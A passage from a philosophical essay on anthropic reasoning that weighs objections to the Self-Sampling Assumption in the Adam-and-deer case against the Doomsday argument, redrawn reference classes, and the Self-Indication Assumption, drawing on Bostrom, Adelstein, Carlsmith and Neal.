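Perhaps following SSA leads to strange decisions only in situations that would almost never arise. Ćirković suggests in a footnote that if SSA is valid, some disaster may prevent a world government like UN++ from ever forming. Bostrom similarly argues that if UN++ carried out its plan, either the bursts would fail to happen, which would be a remarkable coincidence, or we would be among the first few of an astronomical number of people, which is even less likely under SSA. Someone who accepts SSA should therefore consider it extremely unlikely that UN++ will ever carry out the plan.

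Adelstein attributes a fuller version of this reply to a 2004 paper by Ćirković. In this version, Adam should expect to have few descendants even if no deer comes, because something else will probably go wrong with his plan. He therefore doesn't need to believe that an improbable deer will appear.

Adelstein gives four answers. First, we can choose a case in which nothing else is likely to go wrong. Suppose that a nuclear device will destroy the world if a random number generator, which picks a whole number from 1 to 50, produces 47. The world faces few other threats and otherwise has a long future. If survival would multiply the total number of people by a thousand, as in Bostrom's Doomsday example, SSA raises the credence in a 47 from 2% to about 95%. Adding a one in a thousand chance of equally early extinction from other causes only lowers this to about 91%. Adam's deer is much less likely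 than a 47, so small doubts about his plan can undermine his confidence in it.

The second answer is that we can imagine people who know enough to be sure of the set-up, perhaps because their physics is very simple or because they have had a convincing revelation. They might even be justified in believing in the set-up but mistaken. Adelstein thinks they should not expect a run of royal flushes in either case. Bostrom similarly suggests that the people in these stories could have worked hard to check every condition.

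Third, we can ask what follows from a belief even if nobody could rationally hold it. For example, someone who is certain of a proposition should accept a bet on it at even odds, whether or not such certainty is ever justified. So we can judge SSA by what it implies for an Adam who is sure of the set-up, even if no real Adam could be.

Adelstein's fourth answer is that the reply also has a strange consequence. Adam and Eve have firmly decided to have a child unless a deer comes, yet the reply implies that they should expect not to have one, just because a child would have so many descendants. This answer adds less than the others, since it applies the same disputed intuition about consequences to Adam's own behaviour. The random number generator is a harder case for a supporter of SSA, because it requires neither a miracle nor extraordinary certainty.

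### Can the Doomsday argument survive if Adam's reasoning fails?

Someone might reject Adam's expectation but keep the Doomsday argument if some difference between them justified this. The size of the shift is a poor justification, since Bayes' theorem works the same way whether the populations differ by a factor of a thousand or a billion.

Another possible difference is how well we know the starting probabilities. In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott imagines that astronomers discover an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth within days and would kill everyone if it did. The Doomsday argument either changes this figure, which overrides well-established astronomy, or adds nothing to what the astronomers have told us. If a second asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting Mars, the argument would change our credence about the Earth but not about Mars, although the physical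 evidence is equally good for both.

Northcott thinks the Doomsday argument lowers the probability of an impact, because it implies that humanity will last much longer than a few days. The calculation used for Adam gives the opposite result. With a total of 60 billion people ever living if there is an impact and 200 trillion if there isn't, the credence in an impact rises from 50% to about 99.97%. The dilemma is the same whether the probability rises or falls.

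Northcott holds that the Doomsday argument can be of interest only where the empirical probabilities are uncertain. If Adam had good records of how often deer pass, this would separate his case from the Doomsday argument, since nobody has comparable records of human extinction. Northcott treats the argument's prediction and the empirical one as two estimates, like opinion polls, and gives more weight to the more certain one. In Bostrom's calculation, however, birth rank is evidence that changes whatever credence we start with, not a second estimate, and the multiplier depends only on the population sizes. Uncertainty about the starting credence makes the result harder to check, but it doesn't make the calculation more legitimate.

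Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, finds other faults in the usual Doomsday argument. It uses only two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, although many more of the possible totals are large than small. If we start with equal credence in every total up to some enormous limit, our birth rank makes a total of exactly 100 billion a thousand times more probable than one of exactly 100 trillion. But a total somewhere among the thousand or so numbers just above 100 trillion is then at least as probable as a total of exactly 100 billion. Schwarz adds that we know much more than our birth rank, for instance that the human population has been growing, which favours a larger future population.

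Schwarz gives a version of the Doomsday argument that avoids these faults, so they don't distinguish the argument from Adam's neat calculation. In this version, we have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. We start by giving each possibility a 50% probability, and our early birth rank then makes us almost certain that the digit is even. This seems as unreasonable as Adam's reasoning.

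A supporter could also say that a known objective chance always overrides birth rank. Quantum Joe would then keep his credence at 10%, while the Doomsday argument could still apply, since we don't know the chance of extinction. But this reply wouldn't cover the digit in Schwarz's device, the digit of pi or Eve's card. Each of these is already fixed, so none has an objective chance of 50%, one in ten or one in 52 that could override birth rank.

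Pereira offers a more promising distinction, based on the idea that all equally plausible outcomes happen somewhere, which Pereira calls the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis. If so, billions of people live in other worlds, whatever the deer near Adam's cave do. These people count as outsiders under Bostrom's no-outsider requirement, so being one of the first two people in his own world no longer gives Adam a reason to expect a deer.

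A Doomsday argument about civilisations in general still works. Pereira compares two hypotheses about all the worlds that reach 60 billion people. On the first, they all end after 120 billion people have lived, and on the second, after 1,200 billion. Being the 60 billionth person in one's world is ten times more probable on the first hypothesis, so if the two start out equally probable, the first rises to about 91% and the second falls to about 9%. Outsiders don't cancel this shift, because their worlds are also smaller if the first hypothesis is true.

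Someone who believes in many inhabited planets could draw the same distinction without accepting Pereira's hypothesis. Birth rank would be evidence about how large civilisations usually become, but almost no evidence about a particular deer or asteroid. This version of the Doomsday argument therefore can't raise the probability of a danger that threatens only the Earth. Anyone who thinks that humans are the only observers, as Bostrom's version assumes, can't use it at all.

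## Can Adam's expectation be avoided with another reference class or the Self-Indication Assumption?

Adam would not have to expect the deer if many planets were inhabited, but his story rules that out. Without changing the story, he could avoid the expectation by leaving his descendants out of his reference class, or by keeping them in and adding the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which his own existence is evidence that many people exist.

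### Sampling moments instead of people

Bostrom presents his own way to avoid Adam's expectation in *Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*. SSA deals with uncertainty about which observer you are, but you can also be unsure which part of your life you are in. For example, a man with severe amnesia might spend two hours in one room and then an hour in another. At any moment, he should be two-thirds confident that he is in the first room. To cover such cases, Bostrom divides lives into observer-moments, which are brief stretches of equal length. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all those in its reference class.

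This alone doesn't remove Adam's expectation. If everyone lives equally long and the reference class contains every observer-moment, the odds of a deer appearing still rise by a factor of *N*/2. But Bostrom argues that a person's reference class may now change with what they know, and illustrates this with a case called the Incubator.

A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates two observers in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the black-bearded observer. The observers know all this. Each spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, when he can see his beard in a mirror. Each hour of an observer's life counts as one observer-moment.

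Suppose you have just seen that your beard is black. If all observer-moments share one class, there are four of them on heads and two on tails, and on either outcome exactly one belongs to someone who has seen a black beard. Your evidence had a probability of 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, so your credence in heads falls from 1/2 to

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

This is a small version of the deer calculation. Like Adam, the black-bearded observer would exist whichever outcome occurred, and his evidence counts against the outcome that adds other people.

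Now suppose there are three reference classes: moments in the dark, moments after seeing a black beard, and moments after seeing a white one. If you have seen a black beard, you are the only member of your class whichever way the coin fell. Your evidence was therefore certain on both outcomes, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2.

Adam can do the same. If his class leaves out his descendants' observer-moments, his birth rank no longer favours a deer, and his credence stays at one in ten thousand. But the class has to leave out nearly all of them, because even a few hundred would make a noticeable difference:

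| Later people in Adam's class | Multiplier | Adam's credence in a deer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 101 | 1% |
| 20,000 | about 10,000 | 50% |
| All 2 billion | 1 billion | 99.999% |

### Permitted, but not required

An argument seemed to prove that the black-bearded observer must lower his credence in heads. While still in the dark, he can work out that he is certain to have a black beard if the coin landed tails and has a probability of one half of having one if it landed heads. When he sees the beard, he should update his credence in heads to 1/3.

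Bostrom replies that the observer loses indexical information as well as gaining it. The observer can no longer truly think "this observer-moment doesn't know its beard colour", and "this observer-moment" now refers to a different observer-moment. So he doesn't have to keep the conditional credences he worked out in the dark.

If this is right, Adam is free to expect the deer or not to expect it. Bostrom says that anyone willing to accept the strange results can go on using the universal class. He regards those results as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to prefer a narrower class. He also suspects that the choice of class will always be partly subjective, like a person's choice of credences before seeing any evidence.

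The choice of reference class still has limits. The narrowest possible class contains only the observer-moments that you couldn't tell apart from your own. Using it would free Adam from expecting the deer, but Bostrom rejects it because observations then couldn't favour one theory of a very large universe over another. In the background radiation example, everyone in your class has measured 2.7 kelvin on either theory, so the measurement favours neither.

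Bostrom gives a simpler example with three rooms. On one theory, two rooms hold black-bearded people and one holds a white-bearded person, and on the other theory the numbers are reversed. If you have a black beard, you should give the first theory a credence of 2/3, but if you use the narrowest reference class, your credence stays at 1/2.

Bostrom therefore wants a reference class that contains all "relevantly similar" observer-moments. He explores grouping people who are applying the same rule to the same question. Adam's descendants already know that no deer came, so they have nothing to guess, whereas cosmologists who get different measurements are all still guessing about the universe. He admits it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule.

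### Objections to redrawing the class

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, calls the move ad hoc, arguing that nobody would think of changing the class when the lights come on except to get the desired answers in cases like Adam's. Bostrom's point about lost information doesn't answer this, because it shows at most that the change is allowed. His comparison with starting credences helps a little, as Carlsmith grants, but it gives the theory a second subjective element that nobody can explain. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison because a choice of reference class, unlike a starting credence, isn't a belief about the world and so shouldn't affect what we believe about the facts.

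Carlsmith also tests the move on a coin toss that creates a million people either way. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one person gets a red jacket and the rest get blue ones. You see that yours is red. If your reference class contains all million people, you were certain to get a red jacket on heads and had a one in a million chance on tails, so your credence in heads rises from 50% to 99.9999%. Bostrom needs this answer, because cosmologists use the same reasoning to choose between theories of a very large universe. But if your reference class contains only people who have seen a red jacket, your credence stays at 50%.

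Appealing to lost information doesn't help here either. You are no longer ignorant of your jacket's colour, just as the Incubator's observer is no longer ignorant of his beard, yet here Bostrom wants you to update. He could use a narrow reference class for the Incubator and a broad one for the jackets, but Carlsmith thinks the cases are too similar for that and doubts that Bostrom intends it.

Grouping people by whether they are still guessing also gives the wrong answer. Anyone who sees a blue jacket knows that the coin landed tails, so only people with red jackets are still guessing, and your credence stays at 50%. If just one of the million jackets on heads were blue, nobody could be sure how the coin had landed, so everyone would belong to the class and your credence would jump to 99.9999%. One jacket shouldn't make so much difference. Bostrom may still be right that Adam's class is narrow,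 but he has no clear rule that makes it narrow for Adam and broad for cosmologists.

Another objection is that the move breaks the ordinary rules for updating beliefs. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein imagines an Adam who doesn't know who he is or what year it is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or has enough to bring the total number of people to ten billion. He can't leave later people out of his reference class, because he might be one of them. Then a voice from heaven tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be first if there is only ever one person, but had a one in ten billion chance of being first otherwise, so ordinary updating makes him almost sure that he will have no descendants.

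The shift would also make some very unlikely outcomes probable. Suppose God will give Adam a wife and billions of descendants unless twenty fair coins all land heads. The ordinary chance of twenty heads is about one in a million, but multiplying the odds by ten billion makes them about 9,500 to 1 in favour.

Bostrom can answer that Adam loses information when he hears the voice, because he no longer knows "I am someone who doesn't know his birth rank". He may therefore adopt a new reference class and keep his credence in a large population at 50%. But Adelstein points out that anyone who reasons this way can predict which way their credence will move. Adam's credence will stay at 50% if he learns that he is first and rise to 100% if he learns that he is a later person. Before the voice speaks, the chance that he is first is about one half, so he should expect his credence to average about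 75% afterwards. Someone who expects this should already have a credence of 75%.

The original Adam has always known that he is one of the first two people, so he never makes this change. Adelstein's case counts against him only if people with the same evidence should have the same credence, however they got that evidence. That requirement is reasonable and Bostrom doesn't deny it, so he has to say that the ignorant Adam may ignore what his earlier credences implied.

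In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) defends the same kind of step in another puzzle. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Bostrom holds that her credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and stay there when she learns that it is Monday, although ordinary updating would raise it to 2/3. He argues that this is consistent with Bayesian principles.

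*Sleeping Beauty should remain pure*, an essay on LessWrong, replies that if people could abandon their earlier conditional credences because their position had changed, little would remain of Bayesian updating. Carlsmith similarly notes that we lose indexical information whenever a clock moves from 7:00 to 7:01, but that nobody thinks this lets us ignore what we learn in that minute.

The essay also discusses a bookmaker who offers Beauty two bets. The first, offered at each waking, pays her $10 if it is Monday and the coin is heads, costs her $20 if it is Monday and the coin is tails, and has no effect on Tuesday. On Monday he then tells her the day and offers an even bet of $15 on tails. Each bet looks fair given her credences at the time, but together they lose her $5 however the coin lands. Bostrom answers that she should refuse the first bet, because on tails she would face it twice.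 *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* counters that the Tuesday bet never pays out and so can't matter. This is correct if Beauty considers only the effects of her present choice. An evidential decision theorist would also treat accepting now as evidence that she accepts on Monday, and could refuse the bet.

### How the Self-Indication Assumption cancels the shift

SIA needs no change of class when the lights come on. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, express it as

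P(*n* observers exist | I exist) ∝ *n* × P(*n* observers exist),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the boost.

To explain the idea, Olum imagines an experimenter who tosses a fair coin to decide how many people to pick at random from a large pool of volunteers. She picks ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each person in a numbered room. If she picks you, you should be about 99% confident that the coin landed tails. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, your confidence should return to 50%. Olum thinks that coming into existence is like being picked. People who use SSA without SIA reason as if the experimenter had guaranteed them a place before tossing the coin.

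Applied to Adam, SIA multiplies the odds on a large population, and so the odds against a deer, by *N*/2. His early birth rank multiplies them by 2/*N*. Hence

odds against a deer = (1 − *d*)/*d* × *N*/2 × 2/*N* = (1 − *d*)/*d*.

If two billion people will exist without a deer and only two with one, then under SIA Adam's existence raises the odds against a deer from 9,999 to 1 to about ten trillion to 1. His birth rank brings them back to 9,999 to 1, so he expects no deer. The two factors cancel for any number of descendants, so Adam can't change the result by threatening to have more. They also cancel if there are outsiders, because SIA then multiplies the odds against a deer by (*K* + *N*)/(*K* + 2) and SSA multiplies the odds in favor of one by the same factor.

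Neal proves that when SSA and SIA are combined, the reference class makes no difference as long as it includes everyone who could have your evidence. SIA multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the size of the class and SSA divides it by the same number, which leaves only the number of people with your evidence. Carlsmith therefore prefers to state SIA without reference classes and simply count the people in your epistemic situation. For Adam, this number is the same whether or not a deer appears.

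### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The main drawback of SIA shows in a case Bostrom calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe down to two, which fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more probable.

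Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally likely, but suggests that we should perhaps consider a theory less likely in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. Bostrom and Ćirković respond with two theories that agree about the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. The philosopher bets $10,000 to win $1,000 that the denser universe is real, and loses when an experiment favors the sparser one. The experiment had only a one in a million chance of misleading, but the philosopher still gives the sparser theory a credence of one in a million and bets again. Ćirković had already concluded that people who reject the Doomsday argument need an alternative to SIA, and the joint paper recommends Bostrom's narrower reference class.

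Carlsmith agrees that this is a very bad result but thinks we should consider accepting it. He notes that nobody should be certain of SIA, so a sensible philosopher would be less confident. He also thinks it somewhat unfair to imagine the philosopher losing repeatedly, since SIA implies that this would almost never happen. These points make the case less embarrassing, but a philosopher who was 90% sure of SIA would still overrule strong experimental evidence.

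Carlsmith's better argument is that SSA is just as presumptuous. Suppose the Earth is at the centre of a finite sphere of space, and two theories disagree about the sphere's size and how many observers live away from the centre, all of whom can tell that they are not at the centre. Both theories imply the same number of people in our situation, so SIA favours neither, and the question is left to physical evidence. SSA strongly favours the smaller universe, because we would be a larger share of its observers. Adelstein gives a similar example, in which archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric humans once lived. A philosopher who uses SSA with a reference class that includes those humans should tell the archaeologists that their data must be wrong.

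Adelstein goes further and defends the philosopher's reasoning directly. In Adelstein's example, there are a googolplex of eggs that could each hatch into a person, and either all of them hatch or only a few million do. Someone who hatches seems to have excellent evidence that all the eggs did. The inference would clearly be sound if everyone had first spent a few seconds inside their egg thinking about the question, and Adelstein claims that those few seconds can't matter.

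Supporters of SSA have a reason to think that the seconds of thought inside the egg matter. If everyone thinks inside the egg, both hypotheses have the same number of observers, and SSA also supports the inference. Without those seconds, people whose eggs never hatch are never observers. The egg case therefore makes SIA easier to understand, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that merely possible people don't count.

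Carlsmith makes the same point with two cases adapted from Armstrong. In the first, God creates ten people in the dark, one with a red jacket and nine with blue. After an hour, he flips a coin and kills the nine in blue if it lands heads, or the one in red if it lands tails. A survivor should be 10% confident that her jacket is red. In the second, God creates only the person in red if the coin lands heads, and only the nine in blue if it lands tails. SIA again gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. Carlsmith doubts that the answer should depend on whether the other people were killed or never created.

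### Copies in sealed rooms

SIA has its own odd implication, similar to Adam's trick. Carlsmith returns to the boulder rolling towards a puppy, but this time you set up a machine that will make a trillion copies of you, with your memories, if and only if the boulder swerves. Each copy will wake in a sealed white room. You then go into a sealed white room yourself.

Before you go in, SIA gives you no reason to expect a swerve. But once you are inside, you can't tell whether you are the original or a copy, and there are about a trillion times as many people in your situation if the boulder swerved. If the ordinary chance of a swerve was one in a million, the odds are now about a million to one that the puppy is alive. Before entering, you could have predicted this change of mind while still expecting the puppy to die.

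Adam could try the same thing by arranging for copies of himself to wake in sealed caves if a deer came. Carlsmith admits this is uncomfortable but thinks Adam's original trick is worse. With SSA, Adam expects the deer as soon as he forms his intention, so an evidential decision theorist in his position would give something up for the chance to use the trick. With SIA, the plan gives him no reason to expect a deer until he has lost track of who he is.

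Adelstein says that SIA can make us confident about past events that led to many people, but not about future ones. This fits the sealed rooms, where the boulder has already swerved or hit the puppy by the time you reason about it. But Bostrom describes a version of Sleeping Beauty in which the coin is tossed after the first waking, and tails leads to a million extra wakings. Similar reasoning makes her almost certain of tails when she wakes on Monday, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. Adelstein's claim therefore holds only for people who know that the event is still to come, as Adam does.

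### Is SIA the only way out?

Adelstein argues that only SIA can avoid Adam's expectation. Learning that you are early makes a small population more likely, and only an earlier increase in the probability of large populations could cancel this.

The argument assumes that people update in the ordinary way when they learn their birth rank, and Bostrom denies this. His position is coherent, but he has to let people abandon conditional credences they held a moment before. The argument also assumes that facts about who you are should affect your credences. Armstrong's decision theory does without such credences, so his Adam doesn't have to judge how surprising it is to be first.

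Neal rejects both SSA and SIA. He thinks you should consider everything you remember, but only as evidence that someone with exactly those memories exists. Someone with Adam's memories exists whether or not a deer comes, and Adam's descendants are very unlikely to share those memories, so Adam's credence that a deer will come stays at about one in ten thousand.

Neal's method avoids Adam's expectation without assuming SIA, but it normally gives the same answers as SSA and SIA together, because a larger population usually makes it more likely that someone has exactly your memories. He accepts the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion when the theories differ in how densely observers fill the universe, but thinks the case shows nothing clear when they differ in the universe's size. He sets aside universes so large that they probably contain exact duplicates of us. In such a universe, someone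 would have your memories whichever theory was true, and Neal's method would face the same problem as Bostrom's narrowest reference class.

Adelstein's claim is therefore too strong, but it holds for people who update on their birth rank in the ordinary way and don't think that larger populations make their existence more likely. In Adam's position, they must expect the deer.
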